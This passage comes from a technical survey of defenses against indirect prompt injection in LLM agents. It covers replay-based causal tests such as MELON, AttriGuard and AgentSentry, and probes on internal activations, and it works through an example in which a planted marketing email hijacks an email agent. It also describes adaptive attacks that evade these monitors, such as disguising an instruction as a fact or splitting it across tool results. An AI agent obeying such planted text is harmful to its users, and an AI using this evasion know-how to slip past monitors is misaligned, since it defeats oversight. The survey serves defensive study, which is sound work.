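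Deleting tool results altogether would flag actions that the user requested. An agent asked to find a report and email it to Alice needs the search result to know which file to attach. Without that result it wouldn't send the email, so the test would wrongly flag the email. Methods that change tool results therefore try to keep the information in them while preventing the agent from following any instructions they contain. All of these tests need only the model's inputs and outputs, so unlike activation probes, they work on a model that another company runs.

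### MELON: replaying without the user's request

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, argue that once a planted instruction succeeds, the agent's next action depends almost entirely on what its tools have returned:

$$P(A_t \mid T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1}) \approx P(A_t \mid O_{1:t-1})$$

Here $T_u$ is the user's task, and $A$ and $O$ are the agent's actions and observations. Their system, also called MELON, tests for this at every step:

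1. The agent proposes its next tool calls as usual, and MELON holds them.
2. MELON puts everything the tools have returned so far into a single made-up file and drops the user's request and the agent's earlier actions.
3. It gives the same model this file with a neutral request, which is to summarize the contents but first follow any instructions in them.
4. It adds the tool calls that the model now proposes to a cache, which it keeps for the whole run.
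5. It compares each held call with every call in the cache. If any two are similar enough, it stops the run. Otherwise the held calls go ahead.

The replay in step 3 collects the actions that planted text could make the agent take, and the comparison in step 5 checks whether the agent is taking one of them. In the email run, the replay after the marketing email arrives would propose marking the contract email as read. If the agent proposes the same call, MELON stops the agent before the call executes. If the agent moves on to the meeting email instead, nothing matches and the run continues. Zhu and colleagues reject the simpler rule of raising an alarm whenever the replay proposes any tool call, because it would also interrupt agents that had resisted the injection.

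The cache is meant to catch delayed hijacks. The replay has no user's task to finish, so it starts on the attacker's task immediately, while the real agent may get to it several steps later. To compare two tool calls, MELON turns each into a short description and measures how similar their embeddings are. For emails it compares only the recipients, because two runs of the same attack can word a message differently. When Zhu and colleagues compared the agent's full responses instead of its tool calls, the share of attacks that succeeded in one test rose from 1% to 17%.

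### AttriGuard: replaying with weakened tool results

He and colleagues leave the user's request in place and change the tool results. For a proposed call $c$, the quantity they would ideally measure is its control effect:

$$\text{CE}_t(c) = \log p_t(c) - \log p_t^{(0)}(c)$$

$p_t(c)$ is the probability that the agent proposes tool call $c$ at step $t$ given the real tool results, and $p_t^{(0)}(c)$ is the probability when the results keep their facts but can no longer steer the agent. If planted text raises the chance of marking the contract email as read from 0.3 to 0.9, the control effect is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. These probabilities aren't available for closed models, so AttriGuard replays the step once with the steering removed and checks whether the agent still proposes the call.

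Before the replay, another language model rewrites each new tool result. It replaces code-like structures with plain descriptions and turns commands into neutral statements. For example, an order to restart a server becomes a statement that the text mentions a restart. A stricter setting also removes reasons that make an action look necessary, such as a claim that the task can't continue without a payment.

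The agent's model then receives the user's request, its own earlier actions and the rewritten results, and proposes a next step. Keeping the earlier actions fixed matters because a replay from the beginning might follow a different plan for reasons unrelated to an injection. AttriGuard allows the original call if the replay contains the same call. If the replay uses the same tool with different arguments, a language-model judge decides whether the original call still fits the user's task. If the replay doesn't use that tool, AttriGuard blocks the call, returns an empty result with a warning, and lets the agent continue.

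He and colleagues also ran the agent on the rewritten results alone, without a comparison. This stopped every attack in the test, but the agent completed only 62% of its tasks when there was no attack, compared with 71% under AttriGuard. Rewriting can remove details that a tool call needs, and this does less damage under AttriGuard because only the replay uses the rewritten results.

### AgentSentry: four replays after each tool result

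*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varies both the user's input and the tool content. The system pauses after each tool result, before the agent's next action takes effect. It then saves the agent's state and replays the pending step without executing any of the resulting tool calls.

In some replays, a probe replaces the user's request. It prompts the model to report whether the content contains text meant to direct the agent, copy that text exactly, and state the action it would lead to. A program then deletes the copied text to produce a cleaned version of the content. Pairing either the request or the probe with either the original or the cleaned content gives four combinations.

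Let $a$ be the action the agent is about to take, and $m$ the action that the probe draws out of the content. $\hat{p}(a)$ is the share of replays in which the agent proposes $a$. Its subscript shows whether the user input was the real request or the probe, and whether the content was clean. AgentSentry computes four scores:

$$\begin{aligned} S^U &= \hat{p}_{\text{request}}(a) - \hat{p}_{\text{probe}}(a) \\ S^R &= \hat{p}_{\text{request, clean}}(a) - \hat{p}_{\text{probe, clean}}(a) \\ S^M &= \hat{p}_{\text{probe}}(m) - \hat{p}_{\text{probe, clean}}(m) \\ S^L &= \hat{p}_{\text{request}}(a) - \hat{p}_{\text{request, clean}}(a) \end{aligned}$$

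$S^U$ measures how much the pending action depends on the user's request, and $S^R$ measures the same thing after cleaning. $S^M$ measures whether the deleted words account for the action the probe drew out. $S^L$ is the most direct test of a hijack, because it measures how much the pending action depends on the deleted words while the user's request is still in place.

The probabilities below are invented. They describe two agents in the email run just after the marketing email arrives. One is about to mark the contract email as read, and the other is about to open the meeting email.

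| User input | Marketing email | Hijacked agent marks the contract email as read | Resisting agent opens the meeting email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real request | As received | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Probe | As received | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Probe | Cleaned | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Real request | Cleaned | 0.30 | 0.95 |

For both agents, the probe draws out the same action, marking the contract email as read, with probability 0.85 before cleaning and 0.05 after it. The scores are then:

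| Score | Hijacked agent | Resisting agent |
|---|---|---|
| $S^U$ | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 | 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93 |
| $S^R$ | 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93 |
| $S^M$ | 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80 | 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80 |
| $S^L$ | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 |

AgentSentry raises an alarm if $S^L$ and $S^M$ are both positive. $S^M$ is high for both agents because both received the planted instruction, but only the hijacked agent has a positive $S^L$.

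This rule can't detect an influence that builds up before the agent acts on it, so AgentSentry also looks at the last three tool results together. It fits a straight line to the three values of $S^U$ and another to the three values of $S^M$, and combines their slopes, $\beta^U$ and $\beta^M$:

$$\mathcal{R} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left([-\beta^U]_+ + [\beta^M]_+\right)$$

The brackets set negative values to zero, so the risk $\mathcal{R}$ rises when the user's influence falls or the content's influence grows. AgentSentry raises an alarm if $\mathcal{R}$ reaches 0.25 and $S^M$ was positive at least once in the window. It also raises one if the agent is about to take a consequential action that the probe elicited from one of the last three results.

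In the published tests, AgentSentry ran each replay only once, at the model's most predictable setting, so every score was 0 or 1. In the email run, the search results and the contract email contain nothing suspicious, so $S^M$ is 0, 0, then 1 when the marketing email arrives. The slope is ½, $\mathcal{R}$ is exactly 0.25, and the alarm goes off even for the agent that resists. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the window rule can raise an alarm when the pending action doesn't depend on the planted text.

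The timing was different in a run that the paper traces in detail. A calendar entry contained an instruction to forward the user's unread email to an attacker. The planted text was there from the first of the three examined tool results, so $S^M$ was 1, 1, 1 and had no slope. $S^L$ was 0, 0, 1, and the alarm came when the agent first tried to read the email. An AgentSentry alarm can therefore mean either that an injection has arrived or that the agent is about to follow one, depending partly on how early the injection came.

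### How well the three methods work

All three papers report results on AgentDojo, averaged over three or four styles of attack. Where a cell has two figures, the first is the rate without the defense and the second is the rate with it.

| Method | Agent's model | Attacks that succeed | User's tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
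| MELON | GPT-4o | 16.1% → 0.2% | 69.1% → 58.8% | 80.4% → 68.0% | 9.3% |
| MELON | o3-mini | 15.8% → 1.0% | 46.5% → 36.3% | 57.7% → 50.5% | not given |
| MELON | Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% → 1.3% | 54.7% → 46.3% | 74.9% → 63.9% | not given |
| AttriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% → 0% | 42.7% → 52.3% | 57.6% → 67.4% | not given |
| AttriGuard | Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% → 0% | 47.7% → 48.0% | 59.8% → 54.4% | not given |
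| AgentSentry | GPT-4o | 26.2% → 0% | 50.4% → 74.1% | 78.4% → 76.3% | 2.1% |
| AgentSentry | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.9% → 0% | 40.2% → 71.7% | 72.2% → 75.3% | 5.2% |
| AgentSentry | Qwen3-Max | 33.2% → 0% | 57.7% → 82.5% | 85.6% → 80.4% | 4.1% |

All three methods stop nearly every attack in these tests, but they differ more in how much of the user's task gets done. MELON ends the run at an alarm, so the task goes unfinished even when the alarm is correct. AttriGuard blocks only the suspicious call, and AgentSentry cleans the context and continues the task. AttriGuard's results leave out 62 of 944 attack cases. In those 62, either the user had let a document decide what to do or the attack needed no tool call. None of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded against AgentSentry, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%.

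The replays roughly double the computation needed to run an agent. MELON needs about twice as many model calls. With Llama, AttriGuard doubled the number of tokens the agent read and nearly tripled the running time. On harmless tasks, AgentSentry raised the average number of model calls from 4.5 to 8.0 and the running time from 17 to 38 seconds. AgentSentry doesn't need four extra calls at each step because it can reuse the agent's live proposal as one of the replays. It can also skip the cleaned replays when the probe finds nothing to delete, since they would be identical to the others.

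Some of these figures look worse when other researchers repeat the tests. Zhang and colleagues found that MELON intervened in 23.7% of harmless tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 9.3% in its own paper. AttriGuard intervened in 25.8% in their tests, and 4.2% of attacks got past it. Many of AttriGuard's interventions probably did little harm, since the agent still completed 73% of the harmless tasks, compared with 78% without a defense. Zhang and colleagues were comparing both defenses with their own system, so they may not have found the best settings for either one. But He and colleagues also found MELON weaker on Llama, where 10.5% of attacks succeeded.

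Results may vary partly because MELON needed a new example for each benchmark and had to ignore certain kinds of tool output to keep false positives down, according to *MetaPI* (2026), a project that turns ordinary agent benchmarks into injection tests. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested MELON on newly written attacks and found that 20% succeeded with it and 17.5% without it. All the rates in that comparison are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so the difference may be a single attack. Still, MELON gave no visible protection in that test. None of the older attacks in the same test worked, even without a defense, because the agent used a recent model. A low success rate for old attacks is therefore weaker evidence that a defense works than it used to be.

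AgentSentry also raises false alarms more often on harmless tasks that resemble attacks. It intervened in 9 of 96 tasks built to resemble long attacks, and in 6 of 36 built to resemble attacks aimed at its weak points. Even at the 2.1% false positive rate it achieved with GPT-4o, only about one alarm in 200 would be real if one run in 10,000 were hijacked.

### Attackers who know about the replay

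He and colleagues built an automated attacker that knew which defense it faced and could see which calls the defense blocked. It could try 200 versions of the planted text for each of 61 AgentDojo cases. When the agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attacker succeeded in 82% of cases against MELON and 6.6% against AttriGuard at its strictest setting. Both defenses had stopped all 61 attacks in their original form. With 500 attempts per case, the success rate rose to 90% against MELON and stayed the same against AttriGuard. When the agent used Llama, the attacker succeeded in 9.8% of cases against AttriGuard.

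This is strong evidence against relying on MELON alone. It is weaker evidence for AttriGuard, because its developers also designed the attack, and an outsider might find approaches that their search missed. The attacker did try to interfere with the defense itself, for instance by demanding that nobody modify or sanitize the text, but this didn't work.

MELON's full title advertises a "provable" defense, which refers to a version that averages its similarity score over $n$ different neutral requests. If hijacked actions have an average score of $\mu$ and the alarm threshold is $\theta$, the chance of missing one is at most

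$$e^{-2n(\mu - \theta)^2}$$

With 100 requests, an average of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.5, the bound is about 0.03%. But it assumes that the scores are independent, which is doubtful when the same model processes the same text every time. It also assumes that the average stays above the threshold, and an attacker who knows about MELON will try to lower that average. Running 100 replays at every step would also take a lot of compute.

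Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry with 36 attacks designed to exploit particular parts of it, such as the short window and the probe. Only 19 of the attacks worked on an undefended agent, and AgentSentry stopped 17 of those, so 10.5% succeeded. With so few attacks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 33%. The 10.5% isn't comparable with AttriGuard's 6.6%, because these attacks didn't improve through repeated attempts, as those from He and colleagues' attacker did.

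### Where the causal test goes wrong

In the MELON paper, all the false positives came from tasks where the user wanted the agent to follow a document, such as paying a bill in a file or completing an online to-do list. The replay without the user's request proposed the same actions because they came from the document. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms reveal a real security risk, because the agent would be following unverified instructions. They have a point about the to-do list, since anyone able to edit the page could abuse it. But people will use agents to pay bills, and an alarm on every bill doesn't help the user identify a fraudulent one.

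He and colleagues exclude such tasks from AttriGuard's scope. They argue that its verdict on them is still correct and that another check must establish whether the document is authentic. AgentSentry has the opposite problem if its probe mistakes a legitimate procedure for an attack, because it may then delete the steps the user wanted the agent to follow.

MELON and AttriGuard can both misjudge an action that the user's task and the attacker's text would each cause. Suppose an email assistant normally marks each message as read after opening it. MELON's replay would propose marking the contract email as read because of the planted text, and the agent might propose the same action as part of its normal routine. MELON would then stop an agent that was ignoring the attacker. If the assistant had been hijacked, AttriGuard would make the opposite mistake and let the action through, because the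 assistant would still make the call after the rewriting.

All successful adaptive attacks on AttriGuard exploited this kind of overlap. The attacker wanted the agent to visit a particular website and needed only to mention that more information was available there. Many agents would follow such a hint while researching a question, and rewriting it as a neutral statement doesn't make the visit less useful. He et al. argue that AttriGuard's verdict isn't an error because the visit plausibly serves the user's task. That seems reasonable for the visit itself, though the page could contain another injection.

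**Changes to the arguments of a legitimate call.** If planted text tells an agent to send an invoice payment to a different account, the replays can detect the change. AgentSentry compares every argument, so it treats a payment to a new account as a different action, and AttriGuard's judge checks for altered recipients. But an attacker can instead present the account number as a fact, without an instruction. MELON's replay then has no instruction to follow, AttriGuard's rewriting keeps the number because it looks like information the task needs, and AgentSentry's probe finds no command to delete. Both attacks that got past AgentSentry in the adaptive test worked this way, using a false recipient in an ordinary-looking record. Zhang and colleagues state that replaying an action can't establish whether a fact is true.

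A model may propose different calls when it receives the same text twice, and even at the most predictable setting, the provider's hardware can introduce small differences. If a legitimate call passed AttriGuard's replay 99% of the time, a task with 18 calls would still have about a one-in-six chance of at least one false block. On travel planning, where runs can be that long, AttriGuard lowered Llama's task completion by about 20 percentage points. The AttriGuard paper attributes this to Llama's instability on long tasks and suggests asking the user to confirm a flagged call instead of blocking it.

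AgentSentry avoids much of this problem because it reuses the earlier results when there is nothing to clean, so chance alone can't create a difference. But a single replay can miss a change in how likely an action is. If planted text raised the chance of an action from 60% to 90%, the agent would probably propose it both before and after cleaning, and $S^L$ would be zero.

**Delayed execution.** MELON's cache lasts for the whole run, but after three tool results AgentSentry discards the actions its probe elicited. Zhang and colleagues tested 96 attacks in which the planted text took effect after a delay, passed through the agent's stored memory, or came in pieces. AgentSentry let 11 through, MELON 32, and AttriGuard 71. MELON also never completed the user's task in this test, because it withheld the email the user had asked the agent to send. AttriGuard may have done badly because its replay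 keeps the agent's earlier actions and stated reasoning. If the agent has already adopted the attacker's plan in that reasoning, the replay may continue the plan even though the tool results no longer contain a command.

The delayed attacks also give the best evidence that AgentSentry's window helps. In half of them, the agent gathered more information than the user had asked for and included it in an email the user wanted sent. The final call looked legitimate because it used the right tool and recipient. AgentSentry let 7 of these 48 attacks through, and 43 when Zhang and colleagues turned the window rule off.

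**Attacks without a tool call.** Zhu and colleagues found that 48 of 66 attacks that MELON missed achieved their goal through the agent's text, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. AttriGuard doesn't check text either. In the email run, both systems might block the attempt to mark the contract email as read, but neither would check the summary that leaves out that email.

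### Cleaning the context and continuing

After an alarm, AgentSentry replaces the affected tool result with the cleaned version and has the agent choose its next action again. It allows an action with outside effects only if the operator's policy permits that tool and the important arguments, such as a recipient, come from the user's request, the trusted parts of the agent's state or the cleaned content. If no such action is available, the agent replies without changing anything.

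In the email run, cleaning would remove the planted instruction from the marketing email and keep the discount offer. The agent would most likely open the meeting email next and then write a summary that includes the contract. Cleaning can therefore prevent the omission as well as the change to the inbox, because the instruction is gone by the time the agent writes its answer. In one of Zhang and colleagues' AgentDojo runs, planted hotel reviews contained an instruction to recommend a certain hotel. AgentSentry cleaned the reviews while the agent was still looking up ratings, and the final answer didn't mention the hotel. The window rule raised the alarm before the planted text had changed any tool call. An alarm raised when the text arrives can therefore be useful, even though it doesn't show that the agent has been hijacked.

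To measure how much continuing helps, Zhang and colleagues compared AgentSentry with a version that stops at every alarm. On 560 attacks against an office assistant, no attack succeeded against either version. The agent completed 92% of the user's tasks when it continued and 55% when it stopped. Continuing also makes a false alarm less harmful, since deleting a few words from a harmless email usually matters less than cancelling the task, unless the agent needed those words. Zhang and colleagues list the loss of needed words among AgentSentry's limits, along with cases in which an attack and useful information share the same passage.

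Cleaning the tool result may not be enough if the agent has already repeated the attacker's instruction in its own reasoning. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026) measured this with a related defense, *CausalArmor*. When an agent is about to take a risky action, CausalArmor removes one part of the context at a time and measures how much less likely the action becomes. If a tool result has more influence than the user's request, a language model cleans that result, and a placeholder replaces all the reasoning the agent has produced since the result arrived. With the placeholder, 0.29% of attacks succeeded, compared with 1.75% when the old reasoning stayed in the context, because the agent sometimes picked up the attacker's goal again from that reasoning.

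CausalArmor also cut the success rate of an attacking model that read the conversation and rewrote a shop's product records to fit it, from 89% to under 4%. When Zhang and colleagues tested CausalArmor, it was much less selective, intervening in 45% to 66% of harmless tasks, and it let through about 12% of attacks. Kim and colleagues concede that an attacker could in principle spread an instruction over several tool results, so that removing any one of them would change little.

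AgentSentry leaves the agent's earlier reasoning in place, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that traces of an attack can survive outside the content it cleans. But Kim and colleagues note that replacing the reasoning makes a run harder to debug, so an operator who wants to investigate the hijack later should keep a separate copy of the original context.

Neither system undoes what the agent has already done. If the alarm comes after the agent has marked the contract email as read, a cleaned context will stop the agent from following the instruction again, but the email will stay marked as read unless the agent or the user notices and changes it back.

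## Reading the model's internal activations

Replaying an agent's steps roughly doubles the computation it needs. Whoever runs the agent's model can instead use a small classifier, which takes less computation, to look for signs of an injection in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. Such classifiers are very good at detecting that an agent has read an injection, but detecting that it is obeying one is much harder.

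### From activations to a score

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its activations or hidden state, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list with information from earlier tokens. The hidden state at the last token before the model starts writing is especially useful to a monitor, because the model computes the first token of its next action from it.

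A linear probe turns a hidden state into a score with a weighted sum:

$$z = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state, $\mathbf{w}$ holds one weight for each number in $\mathbf{h}$, $b$ is a constant, and $p$ is the estimated probability of an injection. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but if one had only two, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1, then $z$ would be 1.5 and $p$ would be 0.82.

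To train a probe, a developer collects the model's hidden states on text with and without injections, then adjusts the probe's weights until its scores separate the two groups. The model itself doesn't change. Probes are deliberately simple because a large classifier might detect an injection through its own computation. If a weighted sum of the hidden states is enough, the model had already computed whether the text contains an injection, or something closely correlated with it.

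### TaskTracker's before-and-after comparison

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, were the first to detect injections this way. They argue that it's too hard to define what counts as an instruction in a text, and that a monitor should look at how the model reacts to the text instead. Their system, TaskTracker, has four steps:

1. The model reads only the user's task, and TaskTracker records the hidden state at the last token.
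2. The model reads the task together with the outside text, and TaskTracker records the hidden state again.
3. TaskTracker subtracts the first hidden state from the second.
4. A linear probe classifies the difference as clean or poisoned.

The subtraction gives the probe a reference point for each request, so one probe can work for users with very different tasks. In both passes, TaskTracker prompts the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, but reads the activations before the model answers. A later test on one model suggested that this prompt wasn't necessary.

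The researchers built more than 500,000 examples by pairing questions with paragraphs and inserting a second task into some of the paragraphs. The inserted tasks were harmless in the training data, such as trivia questions, while those in the test data included malicious requests, coding tasks and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training). On six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the best linear probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen example with an inserted task scores higher than a randomly chosen one without, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

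The AUROC fell to 0.934 on a harder internal dataset with longer documents, several languages and synthetic emails. Retraining on similar data raised it to 0.989, compared with 0.959 for a commercial text classifier.

In all of these tests, the model read one question and one set of documents and then answered. It made no tool calls and took no later steps, so the results don't show what a probe would detect partway through a long agent run.

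### Probes on working agents

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, by Dong, Liu and colleagues, tested probes on agents. They ran eight open models, with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on AgentDojo tasks in 92 combinations of task suite, system prompt and attack. Before each action, they recorded the model's hidden state and labeled it as exposed if the latest tool result contained an injection, regardless of what the agent did next.

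The researchers trained the probes on 8 of the combinations and tested them on 16 whose tasks, system prompts and attacks were all new. The AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979. Model size made little difference, since the smallest model had the highest score and the largest, Kimi-K3, had 0.977. These figures are a bit optimistic because the researchers chose each model's best layer on the same test data.

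In the email run, this probe should raise an alarm after the marketing email arrives and before the agent chooses step 4, whether or not the agent then obeys the injected instructions. Just before the agent writes its summary at step 5, the latest tool result is a harmless confirmation, so the agent no longer counts as exposed under the researchers' definition, even though the hijack is still going on.

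In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared probing the model when it reads the tool result that carries the injection with probing it when it commits to a tool call. They used AgentDojo's banking tasks and labeled runs by whether the agent had been hijacked. The table gives their results for three models, including the share of hijacked runs detected with a threshold that flags 5% of runs that were not hijacked.

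| Model | AUROC at the tool result | Detected | AUROC at the tool call | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.9997 | 100% | 0.985 | 87% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.993 | 97% | 0.846 | 53% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.992 | 99% | 0.893 | 67% |

The detection rates are more useful to an operator than AUROC, which averages over every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use. Dong and colleagues report only AUROC for their main tests. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, recall at a false-positive rate $F$ is

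$$R = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}) - \Phi^{-1}(1-F)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen3-14B, this formula predicts detection rates of 97% and 42%, against measured rates of 97% and 53%, so it is only a rough guide. For the range that Dong and colleagues found, it implies that the probes would catch about 69% to 89% of exposures at a 5% false-positive rate, and 42% to 71% at 1%. At 1% per step, about 18% of clean 20-step runs would still have at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

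A detector has little time to wait for better evidence. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, hijacked agents called the attacker's tool at the next step in 89% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

### Reading an injection and obeying it

Zhu and colleagues' data can't establish whether their probes detect hijacked agents, as they claim, or only the presence of an injection. With three of the nine models, every injected run was a hijack, so a probe that detected only the injection would have scored just as well. The lower scores at the tool call also suggest that the probes weren't detecting the agent's decision, because if they were, they should do at least as well when the agent commits to a tool. Dong and colleagues also found that their exposure signal weakened once the model had written its tool call.

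In the TaskTracker study, Abdelnabi and colleagues checked which injected tasks the models had carried out, and found that the change in activations was about the same whether a model had carried out the task or ignored it. They regard this as an advantage, since detecting any injection is easier than predicting which ones will succeed. But a detector based on this change would again raise needless alarms for injections that the agent resists.

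An agent may fail to protect itself even when the exposure signal is strong. Dong and colleagues examined the reasoning in 634 exposed steps that their probe detected. In many of them, the reasoning either never mentioned the risk or identified it, and the agent went ahead anyway.

An exposure alarm can still be useful if the response is mild. When the probe built by Dong and colleagues detects an injection, their defense inserts a short warning against following injected instructions at the start of the model's reasoning. On the hardest AgentDojo settings, this cut successful attacks on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%, and the agent completed 69% of ordinary tasks, compared with 66% without the defense. Inserting the warning at every step stopped about as many attacks but reduced task completion to 54%. The defense did less well in *CounterSteer*, which tested it on another model against an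 attacker that kept rewriting its injections. About 14% of attacks succeeded, down from 67% without a defense. Often the probe detected the injection and the warning was inserted, but the agent still carried out the attack.

**Predicting whether an attack will succeed.** Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, train separate probes for exposure and obedience. Their probes use attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. A model has many attention heads, and each one distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can draw on. For each head, BASIS computes how much of the weight goes to the developer's instructions rather than to the data:

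$$\rho = \frac{S_{\text{instructions}}}{S_{\text{instructions}} + S_{\text{data}}}$$

An existence probe uses these ratios to detect whether an input contains an injection. A breach probe, trained only on inputs that contain injections, predicts whether the model will follow the injection. BASIS rejects an input only if both scores are high. *DriftNet*'s resisted-injection label similarly separates resisted injections from followed ones, but it does so after the run, while BASIS has to predict the outcome before the model writes anything.

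The next table shows results for Qwen3-8B when judging whether a text is positive or negative. Each level has 500 attacks, and the developer's instructions are more robust at the highest levels. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Instruction level | Attacks the model resists | Rejected anyway | Attacks that succeed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 322 | 40 | 178 | 8 |
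| 1 | 235 | 21 | 265 | 19 |
| 2 | 457 | 42 | 43 | 9 |
| 3 | 450 | 28 | 50 | 6 |
| 4 | 500 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The existence probe alone would reject every attack in the table, including those the model resists. BASIS avoids most of these needless rejections, but predicting whether the model will obey an injected instruction is clearly harder than detecting its exposure to one. Qin and colleagues report the misses as a share of all attacks, which never exceeds 3.8%. At level 2, though, the 9 misses are 21% of the successful attacks, and 42 of the 76 rejections are unnecessary.

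The two probes also rely on largely different attention heads (about 10 for the existence probe and 100 to 300 for the breach probe), which supports the idea that noticing an injection and following it are separate processes inside the model. But the tests covered sentiment, translation, summarization and reading comprehension, so it isn't clear how well the breach probe would work on an agent with a long history.

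**Finding the passage behind a tool call.** *What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AttnLocate, a system that starts from the tool call the agent has just written and measures the attention from its tokens to each part of the outside content. It averages over the attention heads and gives most weight to layers about two-thirds of the way up the model. A small neural network then marks the start and end of the passage that seems to have guided the call, or indicates that there isn't one. The system then applies a policy to check whether the source of that passage has the authority to request such a call.

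In the email run, if the agent proposes marking the contract email as read, AttnLocate should flag the planted lines. The system would then block the call, because an advertiser has no authority over the inbox. If the agent proposes opening the meeting email instead, the planted lines should have had little influence, and the call should go ahead. An alarm also identifies the passage and its source, which investigators of the hijack need.

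Across several models and two benchmarks, AttnLocate caught 93.4% of hijacked calls and wrongly flagged 6.7% of legitimate ones, with an AUROC of 0.956. The passages it marked overlapped the true ones by 0.743 on average, using the same measure as *DriftNet*. If one call in 10,000 were hijacked, only about one alarm in 720 would be real. Some tokens attract a lot of attention regardless of their content. Before Gao and colleagues trained the network to discount these tokens, it flagged 42% of legitimate calls in one test.

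Context length is a bigger concern for long tasks. AttnLocate caught 97% of hijacked calls when the context had at most 256 tokens, but 86% when it had more than 2,048. An agent that has read a dozen emails and web pages could easily have 20,000 tokens in its context.

### When the decision forms

*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) replayed agents many times from the same points in their runs and concluded that agents that reason before acting decide whether to follow an injection during that reasoning, not when they read it. If so, a probe applied when the agent reads the tool result can estimate the risk of a hijack, but it can't detect a decision the agent hasn't made yet. To detect the decision itself, a monitor has to keep running while the agent reasons.

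*CounterSteer* reports that probes on the planted text and the rest of the prompt couldn't predict whether an attack would change a value in a legitimate tool call, such as an account number (AUROC 0.45 to 0.53). Probes applied as the model wrote the value reached 0.82 to 0.90. The model typically quoted the planted sentence in its reasoning before adopting it, and wrote the hijacked value about 1,300 characters into its response. Detecting the attack at that point could still allow the call to be blocked, because the program executes a call only after the model has finished writing it.

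Other researchers tried to find where a model decides to obey an injection by editing its activations and checking whether its behavior changed. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) examined 44 cases in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, obeyed an injection hidden in retrieved text. Replacing the model's hidden state at layer 24 with one derived from cases where it resisted attacks in the user's message turned 42 of the 44 into refusals. A replacement derived from cases where it resisted injections in retrieved text changed only 7, though there were just 16 such examples.

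A probe can separate attacks from ordinary text without reading what causes the agent's action. *CounterSteer* found a pattern in the activations that distinguished attacks cleanly, but editing it left the attack success rate at about 30%. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, had more success with patterns estimated by comparing hijacked runs with runs in which the agent resisted. Editing these patterns at the planted text or just before the action reduced successful attacks, but editing them at random positions had little effect. A monitor can raise a correct alarm without reading the cause of an action, but a developer who wants to detect whether the agent obeys an injection should probably train a probe to distinguish hijacked runs from resisted ones. Both groups contain injections, so the probe can't separate them by detecting the presence of an injection.

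### Scores that reflect something else

A high AUROC shows only that the activations differ between clean and poisoned examples. Inserting an injection makes a document longer, may change its subject, and often adds a question or command. A probe could get a near-perfect score by learning any of these differences.

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested several of them. To check whether TaskTracker was detecting a sudden change of subject, they injected questions about the same paragraph that the user had asked about. They then made the clean text harder by rewriting it to include the same questions as a natural part of the prose, as in "you may be wondering: what's the capital of France?" The results are for Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters:

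| Clean text | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 15 | Layer 23 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraph | 0.98 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Paragraph with the same question | 0.618 | 0.577 | 0.989 | 0.997 | 0.994 |

The scores stayed high even when the subject didn't change, so a change of subject doesn't explain them. But the probes on the early layers did little better than guessing when both kinds of text contained a question, so they must have relied mostly on whether one was present. Probes on the later layers could still distinguish a question in the prose from an instruction to the model. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly what the activations capture.

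Li, Fan and Zhuang raised the same criticism for agents in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of 80 runs. Dong and colleagues respond that shortcuts are mainly a problem with small training sets. As they added training data, the gap between their probe's scores in familiar and new settings narrowed. A probe trained on AgentDojo with Qwen3-8B also scored 0.965 on about 15,000 steps from two other benchmarks and 0.940 on a Chinese version of AgentDojo.

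This is good evidence against shortcuts peculiar to the training settings, but it can't rule out a shortcut that all the attacks share, such as a command addressed to the assistant. The best layer for one of their models, Qwen3.5-9B, was layer 2 of 32. TaskTracker's probes, on a different model, failed the harder test at early layers. One of the two outside benchmarks, AgentDyn, contains helpful instructions from third parties, but Dong and colleagues give only a combined score for both benchmarks, so it isn't clear how often the probe flags such instructions.

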